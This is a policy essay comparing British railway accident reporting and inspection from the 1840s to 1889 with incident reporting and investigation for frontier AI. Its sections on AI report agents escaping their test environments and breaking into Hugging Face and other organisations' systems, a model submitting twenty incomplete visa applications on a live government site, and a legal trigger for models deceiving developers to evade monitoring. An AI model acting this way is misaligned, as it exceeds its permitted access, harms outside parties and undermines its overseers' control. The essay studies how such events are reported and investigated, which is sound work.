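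Adams also concluded that the Massachusetts companies had not reported all their injuries. From 1871 to 1878 the state's returns showed 1,165 deaths and 1,044 injuries, while the British returns for the same years showed more than three injuries for each death. His conclusion was candid, since he had been one of the state's railroad commissioners for most of that time. Farr suspected that the English returns omitted injuries to passengers hurt through their own carelessness. Over three years the companies reported 37 of these passengers killed and 16 injured, compared with 68 killed and 1,557 injured when the passenger was not at fault. He called the 16 "evidently wrong". The companies may not have been hiding anything, because a passenger who fell off a platform through his own fault had no claim and little reason to tell anyone.

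An unusual ratio of injuries to deaths can also have causes other than underreporting. Adams found that train accidents killed passengers at about the same rate in Britain and Massachusetts but injured about three times as many in Britain. He first suspected that Massachusetts was undercounting injuries again, but then decided that the carriages explained the difference. American carriages were heavier and more solid, while most British passengers sat in narrow compartments with bare wooden sides, where they hit their heads.

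A normal ratio of injuries to deaths is even weaker evidence that reporting is complete. Clanricarde's totals show about 2.7 injuries for each death, which looks normal, yet the companies were leaving out four deaths in five, if Farr's figures for 1868 are any guide. They were also leaving out injuries, so the ratio stayed normal. The underreporting is visible only when staff and passengers are counted separately, as they were in the report for 1856.

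### What AI developers must report

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents". Three involve actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of more than fifty casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), developers must report an incident within fifteen days of discovering it, or within twenty-four hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

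The European AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice sets deadlines according to the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. New York's amended RAISE Act will require reports within seventy-two hours. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, describes Illinois as the third American state to enact incident reporting for frontier AI.

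| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1842 notice | Serious injury to a member of the public | 48 hours | Board of Trade | None | £5 a day if wilful |
| 1842 return | Serious accident, with or without injury, if the Board asks | 14 days from the request | Board of Trade | Privileged; not evidence in court | £5 a day |
| EU AI Act and code | Death or serious harm; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect confidential information | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
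| California, SB 53 | Three kinds of actual harm; deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in urgent cases | Exempt from public-records requests | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Broadly as in California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

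The modern penalties are much heavier, but there are almost no data yet. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page through which developers and members of the public can report confidentially, gives no count of reports received. The state's first annual summary, which will leave out names, is not due until 2027. The European AI Office does not appear to have published a count either. When figures arrive, they may well rise for the same reason that the figures for British railway deaths rose after 1871.

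The public's reports deserve more attention than the law gives them. Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. The public's reports are the closest thing the Office has to Farr's death register. If a model breaks into a business's computers, that business has its own logs and no reason to protect the developer.

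A railway company could hardly overlook a collision, but an AI developer may never notice that its model has done something dangerous. California's fifteen-day reporting deadline runs from discovery of the incident, so a developer that monitors its models badly will have fewer incidents to report and will look safer than a careful competitor.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. The incident resembles a passenger train derailment that injures nobody. From 1871, British railway companies had to report such derailments by the next post.

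The result follows from the triggers, because nobody died and an escape is not on the list unless the model also deceived its developer in the way the fourth trigger describes. An earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, would have required a report within seventy-two hours if a model acted in ways no user had asked for and this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that choosing the narrower one had been a mistake.

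OpenAI now seems to agree with at least part of this. It had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It said the framework should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The Board of Trade could add a new class of accident by issuing an order, whereas California has to pass an amendment.

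Europe's code, as written, covers near misses better, because a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable even if nobody is hurt. However, the AI Act's exemption for research and testing may mean that an AI system's escape during a test doesn't have to be reported.

A law that requires reports only of disasters also makes those reports impossible to check. Adams could question the Massachusetts figures because he had both deaths and injuries to compare. If California receives a report of one catastrophe and nothing else, nobody can tell whether the developer had a hundred warnings beforehand or none. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Reports of minor incidents would also serve that purpose.

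Developers could fairly object that agents go wrong constantly and that a duty to report every lapse would produce more reports than the government could handle. The Act of 1871 suggests listing a few events that are easy to recognise and requiring a report of each one, whether or not it causes harm. The list could reasonably start with a model gaining access to an outside computer without permission and a model copying its own weights to another machine. Developers could report either event without having to judge whether it made a catastrophe more likely.

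### Whether a court should see the reports

California exempts incident reports from its Public Records Act, under which anyone can ask for state documents, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley. This stops a journalist or a competitor from requesting a report, but officials may still pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm. The 1842 rule kept a return out of evidence, but California's exemption does not clearly do the same for an incident report, so a developer's lawyers still have the same reason as the railway's solicitor to keep it short.

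Aviation has gone further in separating reports from punishment. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator does not use the reports to penalise pilots unless they involve a crime or an accident. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) looks to aviation safety reporting and other schemes for lessons on monitoring AI after release.

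The objection that secrecy shields companies from the people they hurt has more force for AI than it had for railways. A passenger's lawyer could question the signalman and look at the junction, but when an AI system harms someone, the developer may hold nearly all the evidence. Farr would also have worried about incentives, because he credited passengers' safety to the companies' vigilance, and that vigilance to the "heavy pecuniary fines" they faced in compensation. If a developer could make a damaging fact unusable in court by reporting it, it would fix few of the many problems it reported.

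A privilege can avoid most of this if it covers the report but not the underlying facts. A court could still order the developer to produce its logs, and its staff could still testify, but nobody could quote the account the developer wrote for the regulator. The protection should also lapse if the report is late or knowingly false. The 1842 clause was arguably too generous, because it covered returns about accidents whether or not anyone had been injured.

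No one knows whether the privilege ever made a railway company more candid. The history of staff deaths suggests that fear of the courts was not the main reason companies failed to report them. Farr thought that the families of dead workmen had practically no legal remedy, so the companies had little to fear from reporting those deaths. They still left most of them out because no law clearly required their inclusion. After 1871 the companies had to report them, without any promise of secrecy, and the number of reported deaths rose about fivefold. For deaths and injuries, a firm duty to report and a second source to check the reports against are probably enough. The case for privilege is much stronger for near misses that only the company's own staff saw, because if they say nothing, no outside register will reveal what happened.

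## How railway accidents were investigated and who investigates AI incidents

When a company notified the Board of Trade of an accident, it rarely explained the cause, so the Board sent an inspecting officer to find out. In a typical case of the 1850s, the Board sent him instructions by letter a few days after the accident. He inspected the line at the site, questioned the company's staff and read its rules and timetables. He then sent the Board a report with an account of events, his opinion of the cause and usually some advice. The Board forwarded the report to the company and printed it for Parliament, which also made it available to newspapers. Captain Tyler, who later inspected the Ballynahinch line, wrote three such reports on the Chester and Holyhead Railway in 1856 and signed each within a fortnight of the accident.

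### Powers, officers and inquests

For three decades the inspectors investigated accidents with little legal power. The Act of 1840 prevented companies from keeping an inspector away from a wreck, but it did not oblige signalmen to answer questions or managers to open the company's books. Companies mostly cooperated anyway, perhaps because a refusal would have looked bad in print.

In 1871 the UK Parliament gave railway inspectors the power to summon anyone in a company's management or employment. A witness who stayed away or refused to answer risked a fine of up to £10, and refusing to produce a document could bring a fine of £10 a day. For serious accidents the Board of Trade could order a formal investigation, which sat in open court and took evidence on oath. Either an inspector presided with help from a lawyer or other expert, or a judge or magistrate presided with help from the inspector.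 Every report had to state the causes of the accident, and the Board had to publish it. But Parliament denied the inspectors any power of "interference in the affairs of any company", so an inspector who questioned a manager about a timetable could not order him to change it.

Nearly all the officers came from the Royal Engineers, according to Steamindex's *Inspecting Officers (Railways)*, a collection of short biographies. One officer, Charles Hutchinson, conducted about 1,100 accident inquiries between 1867 and 1895, roughly forty a year, so he probably saw more kinds of collision than almost anyone working for a single railway company. He also carried out 6,500 inspections.

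The investigating officers were experienced, but their independence was less secure. When Captain Joshua Coddington reported on an accident at Jarrow in 1846, railway companies were repeatedly asking him to manage their lines. He soon resigned to run the Caledonian Railway, which guaranteed him the post for ten years. The officers also investigated accidents on lines that they or their colleagues had approved. Britain did not create a separate Rail Accident Investigation Branch until 2005, according to ORR, the current rail regulator.

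A coroner and jury also held an inquest, but only if somebody died. The jury had to decide how that person had died and could send a driver or signalman for trial, so it had a reason to concentrate on the last man who could have prevented the death. From 1871 a coroner in England could ask the Board for an inspector or other expert to sit as his assessor. The assessor wrote his own report, which the Board had to publish, so the public could read a technical account whatever the jury decided.

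### The collision between Conway and Bangor

At 11.33 p.m. on 10 March 1856, a special goods train left Conway, in North Wales, for Bangor, 14¼ miles away. The mail train followed at 11.50. A mile and a half short of Bangor, the mail train's driver came round a curve and saw the goods train at most 300 yards ahead. He braked hard enough that his passengers apparently escaped unhurt. An assistant brakesman who had taken a lift in the goods van jumped or fell from its step and died under the wheels.

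Two explanations for the accident were immediately available, and a jury could have accepted either without looking further. A nut had worked loose in a valve on the tender of the goods train's leading engine, and the train had slowed from 20 miles an hour to 15 or 16. The Conway signalman had also warned the mail driver that a goods train was seventeen minutes ahead, but the driver learned that it was fairly light and had two engines, and decided not to slow down.

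Tyler did some arithmetic instead. In his report to the Board of Trade, he took the usual speeds of the two trains, 20 miles an hour for the goods and 40 for the mail. Let *t* be the number of minutes since the goods train left Conway. The trains meet when they have covered the same distance:

20 × *t*/60 = 40 × (*t* − 17)/60

This gives *t* = 34, so after 34 minutes both trains would have been 11⅓ miles from Conway, with nearly three miles still to run. The goods engine began to fail at about that point, so the mail would have caught the goods train even if its engine had been working perfectly. The actual collision happened a little further on, which Tyler attributed to the drivers not keeping exactly to their usual speeds.

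The same calculation can be applied to the company's rule, which required an interval of only five minutes, followed by five more with a signal at caution. Because the mail ran twice as fast, it would catch the goods train once the goods train had been running for twice its head start. With a five-minute start, the goods train would have been caught after 3⅓ miles. It needed more than twenty-one minutes to reach Bangor first. The staff at Conway had allowed over three times the minimum, which was still too little. The mail was also five minutes late that night, and if it had been on time, it would have caught the goods train after eight miles.

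Tyler did not entirely excuse the mail driver, who "might perhaps have used more caution" on the curves. But he thought it wrong to send a slow train ahead of a fast one and then warn a driver whose job was to be fast and punctual. He mainly blamed time-interval working, and wrote that the company could either lengthen the interval or use the telegraph to run the block system. He thought the telegraph would cost more to install but be more reliable, because an interval depended on someone's judgment each time and gave no protection when an engine broke down.

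Tyler returned in May, after a coal train on the company's Mold branch ran into wagons that had broken loose from a cattle train. The staff had kept the interval the rules required, and he saw no reason to blame any of them. The coal train's driver told him, "I never can stop that train when half-way down the bank." In August an express hit a goods train standing outside Rhyl station. Tyler blamed two brakesmen, but he also printed a letter the station master had written two months earlier, asking for another signal after a narrow escape the night before. A company investigating itself might not have published that letter.

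### The AI incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and in the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had also broken into other organisations' systems. No official had a duty like Tyler's to go and find out why. The companies investigated themselves, and some outside researchers examined the OpenAI case. Legislators and the European Commission sent questions.

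| What Tyler had | Conway and Bangor, 1856 | AI incidents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical traces | Stranded wagons, the curve, the signalman's book | Logs and transcripts, mostly on the developers' computers |
| Witnesses | Drivers, signalman, night porter, brakesman | Staff who ran the tests; the organisations attacked |
| A simple causal model | Two speeds and a head start | Good for a faulty test set-up, poor for the model's behaviour |
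| Independent expertise | An army engineer working for the Board | Outside researchers, if the developer agrees |
| Publication | A full report, printed by the Board | Mostly the developers' own accounts |

The traces may be better than anything Tyler had, because a transcript records what an agent read, wrote and did, step by step, in far more detail than a signalman's book. But there are a great many transcripts, and the developer decides which ones to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case in which the first search missed an incident. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling records to share with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, its staff noticed a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.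 Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and an initial scan picked out 9.2 million for closer review. The company found nothing else as severe.

The fourth incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months and was found because outsiders were about to look at the records, which is a good argument for outside investigators. They would also want to repeat the search with different tools, since Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to review the 9.2 million transcripts of Claude's behaviour.

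AI incidents also have witnesses, but they may have a lot to lose by speaking. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI asking it to protect whistleblowers. Their letter also concerned safety researchers the company had fired. Railwaymen faced a similar risk under the Act of 1871, which could force them to answer an inspector but did not stop their employers from dismissing them for their answers.

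AI incident investigations fall furthest short of railway investigations in explaining causes. Anthropic could explain how its models had reached the internet. An outside partner had built all four tests, and a configuration error left them connected, although the models' instructions said they were in a closed simulation. Tyler would have recognised this sort of finding, because it concerns an arrangement that made the accident likely and that people can change. But it does not explain why a model then acted as it did, and researchers cannot yet reliably determine that from its weights.

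Outside experts investigated the OpenAI case quickly, given how complicated the evidence was. On 26 August, within two months of OpenAI's disclosure, two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). However, no law required OpenAI to let them investigate. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, finds that such "limited, voluntary investigations" produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was narrow.

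Publication has similar limits. In October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a further group of less serious events. In one, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), a model that was supposed to fill in a practice form filed twenty incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website. Anthropic did not name the organisations affected and gave less detail than it otherwise would have, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Both reasons are sensible, but outsiders then have to take the company's word that the events had "minimal real-world impact".

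### The European Commission's questions

The Commission's AI Office has come closest to an official inquiry. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported on 14 October that the Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' reporting, the Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and asked for information about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use.

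In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Its jurisdiction is uncertain because both companies' incidents happened during testing, and lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers them, as Constantin (2026) also reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could get around the Act's research exemption by treating the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

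Even if that argument succeeds, the Commission will be asking whether a company broke the law, whereas Tyler asked why the trains had collided. At Mold he found that everyone had followed the rules, but he still recommended a telegraph because the rules were the problem. A Commission official who finds that a developer followed the rules may have no further reason to pursue the case or publish what went wrong. A company that could be fined will also, reasonably, answer through its lawyers.

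The process is also slow. By December, about five months after OpenAI's disclosure in July, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Part of the delay is justified, because the Commission could not enforce these duties before August and a company facing a large fine deserves a careful procedure. An accident investigator with no power to impose fines could start much sooner.

Axios reported in September that US Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had also opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach (Solender and Curi, 2026). ABC News reported that members of both parties sent OpenAI separate demands for information (*Senators from both parties question OpenAI*, 2026). Senators can attract publicity and sometimes compel testimony, but they are unlikely to work through millions of transcripts.

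### Proposals for an independent investigator

On 8 September, *'Urgency Is Real'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that experts had called for a new federal agency to investigate AI incidents. In November, members of both parties in Congress proposed a review board for cybersecurity and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). An obvious American model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane and train crashes and publishes its findings but does not write the safety rules. Its reports cannot be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to fear them.

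GovAI makes the most detailed case for change. It wants governments to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those during training, testing or internal use. It also wants governments to specify what data developers must preserve and to require better ways of identifying which agent did what. OpenAI notified European authorities of the Hugging Face incident, but European rules do not currently require an outside investigation.

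Preserving evidence probably matters most, because even an investigator with wide powers can do little once the logs are gone. A developer would need to keep the complete transcripts, the exact version of the model and the software around it, and the settings of the test environment. It should also keep the internal messages in which staff discussed earlier warnings, the equivalent of the station master's letter at Rhyl. The organisation that was attacked has its own logs, and the company that rented out the computers may have some too. Ansari describes earlier proposals for such computing companies to act as record-keepers. An investigator could use their records to check the developer's account, as William Farr used the death register.

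With the model and its surroundings intact, an investigator could also rerun the event, which Tyler could not do. Changing one instruction or permission at a time might show which of them mattered. The investigator would need a properly sealed environment and many reruns, because a model can act differently each time from the same starting point. A rare act might not recur in a hundred attempts. Still, finding that removing one permission stopped the behaviour would be useful even without a full explanation of it.

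### Objections to an investigator

Developers will object first to disclosing the evidence, because logs and weights contain commercial secrets and a full account of a break-in could help somebody repeat it. Brundage and colleagues suggest ways for auditors to handle this that would also suit investigators, such as letting a few members of the team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises. The public would get an edited version, while regulators could in some cases see everything. This is less open than the Board's practice, but the Board could publish its account of the curve near Bangor without helping anyone cause another accident.

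Privacy is a more serious objection for some incidents than for others. Ansari points out that monitoring each request to a model directly affects its users' privacy. If an incident happened in the developer's own test, there may be no customer conversations to protect. But if a public chatbot harmed somebody, the relevant logs could include confidential medical or legal information, and an investigator should have to show why each set of logs was necessary.

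A government body might also lack the skill to investigate AI incidents, which is partly why Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors. The Board of Trade's officers were not railwaymen when they started, and they learned by investigating accidents. But a Royal Engineer could check Tyler's sum in a minute, whereas the government would have to compete with developers for AI investigators, at salaries few governments pay. Hiring outside researchers for each case would help if the government chose and paid them.

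Governments also have to decide whether the regulator or a separate body should investigate AI incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a study of nine safety-critical industries, compares reporting systems run by regulators with those run by other government agencies. Using the regulator is cheaper because it already has staff and legal powers, but it may have to judge its own earlier decisions, as the Board's officers sometimes did. This conflict of interest is still small because few governments approve AI models before release. It would grow if they adopted a rule like the 1842 inspection rule. Britain took 165 years to separate railway accident investigation from regulation, and it would be easier to separate the two for AI from the start.

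An investigator of this kind could still only advise. GovAI proposes requiring developers to produce plans for fixing what went wrong and having officials check that they carry out the plans. Victorian railway inspectors had no such backing for their recommendations. By August 1856, the inspector Tyler had recommended the telegraph to the Chester and Holyhead company three times in five months, but the company had no legal duty to install it.

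## From advice to compulsion: signals, brakes and the Act of 1889

The Chester and Holyhead company could ignore Tyler's advice because, until 1889, no law let the Board of Trade order a company to change the signals or brakes on a line already open. The Board could demand good signalling on a new line before it opened. For older lines it relied on inspectors' reports, circular letters and, from the 1870s, statistical returns. This worked better than one might expect for signals and rather badly for brakes.

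### Clayton Tunnel, 1861

Companies already knew about block working when the inspectors began to press for it. Hansard records that in June 1856 James MacGregor of the South-Eastern Railway told the Commons that his company held each train at a station until the telegraph confirmed that the train ahead had cleared the next one. In March 1861, according to Hansard, another member cited a committee that had heard much evidence for enforcing the use of the telegraph and argued for giving the Board more powers. Parliament did not act on his argument.

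On Sunday 25 August 1861, the London, Brighton and South Coast company sent three passenger trains out of Brighton in about seven minutes, although its rules required five minutes between trains. Five miles on, they reached Clayton Tunnel, where the company did use a form of block working. A signalman at each end, Killick at the south and Brown at the north, telegraphed the other when a train entered or left.

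Tyler worked out what happened next in *1861 Clayton Tunnel*. The first train should have turned a signal to danger automatically as it passed, but the mechanism failed, so the signal was still at clear when the second train arrived about three minutes later. Killick ran out and waved a red flag at the second driver, who saw it as he entered the tunnel, stopped inside and began to back out. Killick could not see that the train had stopped, and he telegraphed Brown to ask whether it was out. Brown thought he meant the first train and answered yes. Killick then showed a white flag to the third train, which hit the second about 200 yards inside the tunnel. The collision killed 23 people and injured 176.

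Tyler treated both signalmen's mistakes as secondary. The tunnel had one telegraph needle for two tracks, so the men could not leave it pointing to "train in" while a train was inside, and they had to rely on memory. With a separate needle for each track, pinned at "line blocked" until the train came out, Brown could have read the right answer from the needle. Neither man kept a written record. They had also agreed to work twenty-four hours on alternate Sundays to get a full day off, but they had only just come on duty, so tiredness probably played no part.

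The company already used block working on the twenty miles nearest London, and Tyler wanted it between Brighton and Hassock's Gate, the station beyond the tunnel. According to the modern notes accompanying Tyler's report, the company did nothing about this at the time. It argued that better mechanical safeguards would make the men less alert, and that the failure of one had started this accident. The argument has some merit, since Tyler himself had never recommended self-acting signals for general use, for much the same reason.

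### What the returns achieved

From 1873, railway companies had to report how much of their line used the block system and how many of their points were interlocked. Parliament printed the figures, so anyone could compare them with an inspector's finding that the block system would have prevented a collision.

In 1879 Viscount Sandon, then President of the Board of Trade, explained why companies needed the pressure. He said that managers did not like to ask their directors for a large sum unless there had been a terrible accident, and that directors did not like to tell shareholders that the dividend would fall. His figures for ten of the principal companies, recorded in Hansard, appear below with later figures for the Great Northern Railway of Ireland, a much less advanced company.

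| Date | Companies | Block working | Points interlocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | Ten principal companies | Not given | 27 to 40 per cent |
| 1873 | The same ten | 16 to 77 per cent | Not given |
| End of 1878 | The same ten | 67 to 94 per cent | 44 to 56 per cent |
| July 1889 | Great Northern of Ireland | 23 of 518 miles (4 per cent) | Not given |
| End of 1890 | Great Northern of Ireland | 14 per cent of double line, under 9 per cent of single | 125 of 473 cases (26 per cent) |

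The rise in block working is impressive, given that the law did not require companies to adopt it. Interlocking spread more slowly. Sandon's earlier figure dates from three years before the Act, so some of the increase may not be due to the returns. Still, Tennant, a railway director, gave the Board most of the credit. He told the Commons in 1879 that the companies had at first disapproved of these devices, and that the Board had brought them into use without any direct power to enforce them.

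However, the railway companies supplied these figures. In a later debate recorded in Hansard, a member called the returns untrustworthy and said that companies evaded the absolute block system in practice on many lines they had reported as using it.

Companies were slow to adopt continuous brakes. The Board had told them in September 1858 that most trains had too little brake power, and in August 1877 it issued a circular listing five conditions for a good continuous brake. Drivers and guards had to be able to apply it instantly, and it had to apply itself in an accident, work on every vehicle, be used every day and be made of durable materials. Adams covers the dispute in *The Battle of the Brakes*, a chapter reprinted by Catskill Archive. At the end of 1878, about a sixth of passenger locomotives and a fifth of carriages had continuous brakes of any kind. In the previous six months, the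 companies had fitted 127 locomotives out of about 4,000, a rate at which they would have needed another thirteen years to finish. More than half of the 127 had received a brake that failed three of the Board's conditions.

Smith's vacuum brake was cheap and simple. The driver applied it by drawing air out of a pipe that ran the length of the train, so it failed if the pipe broke. The Westinghouse automatic brake kept compressed air in the pipe and came on when that air escaped.

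The London and North Western had fitted 2,052 carriages by June 1879, more than any other company, but with a brake that its locomotive superintendent had partly invented. The Board had told the company that nobody could reasonably call this a continuous brake. The totals alone would have made the company look like the leader in brake safety. Its chairman, Richard Moon, said that no man in his senses would risk a train with a self-acting brake.

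I think publicity worked less well for brakes mainly because carriages travelled over several companies' lines, whereas a company could install block signals on its own line without consulting anyone. When a train included carriages with incompatible brakes, the crew had to go back to hand brakes. A company that chose a brake early might find that its neighbours had chosen an incompatible one. Publishing each company's progress did little to settle which brake they should all adopt, and engineers with their own patents did not want a rival's brake chosen.

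### The companies' case in 1877

A Royal Commission on railway accidents, appointed in 1874, recommended in 1877 that the law require every train to be able to stop within 500 yards. According to Hansard, a government minister told the Commons in April 1877 that the government preferred to ask the companies first what they would do voluntarily. Later that month Viscount Bury argued against compulsion in the House of Lords. He said he was speaking for public safety and not for the companies, but the companies used most of the same arguments.

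His main concern, in the speech printed in Hansard, was responsibility. A company that chose its own equipment had to answer for it. If the Board chose the equipment, the company could blame the Board for any failure, and the Board would eventually become answerable for the whole line. The Board would also have to learn the business from the managers it was supposed to direct, and so would become "their mere mouthpiece".

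Bury also expected compulsion to stop improvement, because a company with the approved device would have no reason to look for a better one. He thought compulsion unnecessary in any case, since he believed companies stayed careful when liability rested on them alone. Under Lord Campbell's Act of 1846, the family of a person killed through a company's fault could sue for compensation. Train accidents had killed 155 passengers in about 1,863 million journeys over four years, or one death for every twelve million journeys.

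He even thought continuous brakes were dangerous, because drivers would keep up their speed until the last moment and then brake hard, which would strain the carriages and might break axles. He would have preferred to limit trains to 40 miles an hour.

Near the end of his speech, Bury conceded that if Parliament wanted to demand something of the companies, it should put the requirements in a Bill and let the Board excuse companies where appropriate. So he was objecting less to compulsory standards than to letting officials invent them.

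### How the arguments stood up

The Clayton Tunnel accident weakens the argument about responsibility. The Brighton company had sole responsibility for its trains in 1861, yet its traffic manager did not know that the station master was sending them out less than five minutes apart. The company had also been open to claims under Lord Campbell's Act for fifteen years. To keep responsibility with the companies, Alexander Macdonald, a member who spoke for working men in the 1879 debate, suggested that the Board set conditions and let each company choose a brake that met them. No company could then say after an accident that it had only followed the Board's orders.

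The worry that legal standards would discourage improvement is better founded. Sandon put it best in 1879, when he said that a government minimum soon becomes the maximum. If the law demanded a stop within 500 yards, no company would look for a brake that could stop a train in 100.

Signalling did not develop as Sandon had predicted. *The First Principles of Railway Signalling* (Byles, 1910) describes how an accident at Wigan in 1873 led companies to add a lock and a bar that prevent a signalman from moving points under a passing train. Around 1890, as interlocking became compulsory, they began to fit detectors that stop a signal from clearing when the points lie the wrong way. Brakes fit Sandon's prediction better. Railways in Britain largely settled on an automatic vacuum brake, and British Railways was still fitting it in the 1950s, long after most other countries had adopted compressed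 air. The law required continuous brakes only on passenger trains, and many goods trains ran without them for most of the next century. Cost probably mattered more than the Act in both cases, but the Act gave companies no reason to go further.

The claim that the brakes were dangerous was the easiest to test. In 1875 the Royal Commission held trials near Newark, in which eight brakes competed, each on its own train of a locomotive and thirteen carriages. Engineers made about seventy runs over six working days and recorded the results. With hand brakes alone, a train averaging 47 miles an hour took 1,120 yards to stop. The Commission used the performance of the Westinghouse automatic, the clear winner, to work out how quickly a train on level ground ought to stop. It took 275 yards at 50 miles an hour as its base and made the distance rise with the square of the speed, *v*:

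distance in yards = 275 × (*v*/50)²

At 47 miles an hour this gives a stopping distance of about 243 yards, less than a quarter of the distance with hand brakes. The results for ordinary trains surprised the people who ran them. According to Harrison, a railway engineer who sat on the Commission, drivers and guards had been guessing at their stopping distances, and some general managers had thought trains could easily stop within 200 or 400 yards.

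Arthur Peel, a former official spokesman for the Board, told the Commons about an accident on the London and North Western in 1877. Workmen had taken up 30 yards of track. The driver of a train doing 40 miles an hour had 1,500 yards' warning, but the train still ran into the gap at six miles an hour. Afterwards some wheels were hot, some lukewarm and some cold, because four men had each applied the brakes at a different time. By the Commission's formula, a good continuous brake would have stopped that train in 176 yards.

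Six days of trials could not show whether years of hard braking would weaken axles. Experience abroad was better evidence on that point. William Baxter, the member for Montrose, said that American railways had begun using continuous brakes nine or ten years earlier and now had them on three-quarters of their passenger vehicles. Several directors pointed out that the brakes sometimes failed, and Peel replied that interlocking and the block system occasionally failed too.

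Baxter also had figures on the harm done by the delay. Inspectors had investigated 1,234 accidents between 1870 and 1876, and thought efficient brakes might have prevented or mitigated 952 of them, or 136 of the 176 in an average year. The inspectors had been recommending these brakes for years, and "mitigated" could cover a fairly small improvement, so the number prevented outright must be lower. Sandon accepted the proportion, calling it "a great fact", but still declined to legislate until he had seen more of the returns.

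Block working had its own weaknesses. Adams, in another chapter on Catskill Archive, describes a signalman on London's Metropolitan line in 1873 who became flustered, reported a tunnel clear and sent a second train into the one stalled inside. Adams was more worried about non-automatic brakes, which worked so reliably that crews came to trust them completely. In 1879 he predicted that only "some not-to-be forgotten catastrophe of the first magnitude" would end their use.

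### Armagh, 12 June 1889

Ten years later, about 940 people, most of them children on a Sunday school outing, boarded an excursion train at Armagh in the north of Ireland. The train had fifteen vehicles and a non-automatic vacuum brake. Sinton Family Trees' *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* (2002) reproduces the official report by Major-General Hutchinson, the inspector who conducted some 1,100 accident inquiries.

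The driver, Thomas McGrath, had expected thirteen vehicles and at first objected to taking fifteen. The station master answered that other drivers did not grumble. James Elliott, the company clerk in charge of the excursion, arranged for another engine to push from behind, but McGrath then said he could manage without it. The train left at about 10.15 and climbed more and more slowly. Some twenty minutes later it stopped about 200 yards short of the summit.

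Elliott decided to take the front five vehicles on to the next station and come back for the other ten. A porter uncoupled the train, which disconnected the brake pipe and left the rear part held only by the hand brake in the last van and some stones under the wheels. To get started, McGrath let his engine roll back a foot or so. The front part bumped the rear part, which crushed the stones and began to run down the hill towards Armagh.

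The line's rules required only a ten-minute interval between trains, so the next passenger train had already left Armagh. Its driver saw the runaway carriages about 500 yards ahead and slowed to about five miles an hour before they hit his engine at perhaps forty. By 8 July, 78 people had died, 22 of them aged fifteen or under. Staff had locked many of the carriage doors to keep out people without tickets, which probably stopped some passengers from escaping before the carriages gathered speed.

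| Step | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The engine stalls on the hill | A second engine; none of the three measures in the Act |
| Elliott divides the train and the rear part loses its main brake | An automatic brake, which would have stayed on or applied itself |
| The front part bumps the rear part and sets it rolling | An automatic brake |
| The next train sets off up the hill | The block system |
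| The carriages hit the approaching engine | The block system would have kept the engine at Armagh, where a collision would have been less violent |

Interlocking would have made no difference to any of these steps, but Parliament made it compulsory anyway. Other accidents provided strong grounds for requiring it.

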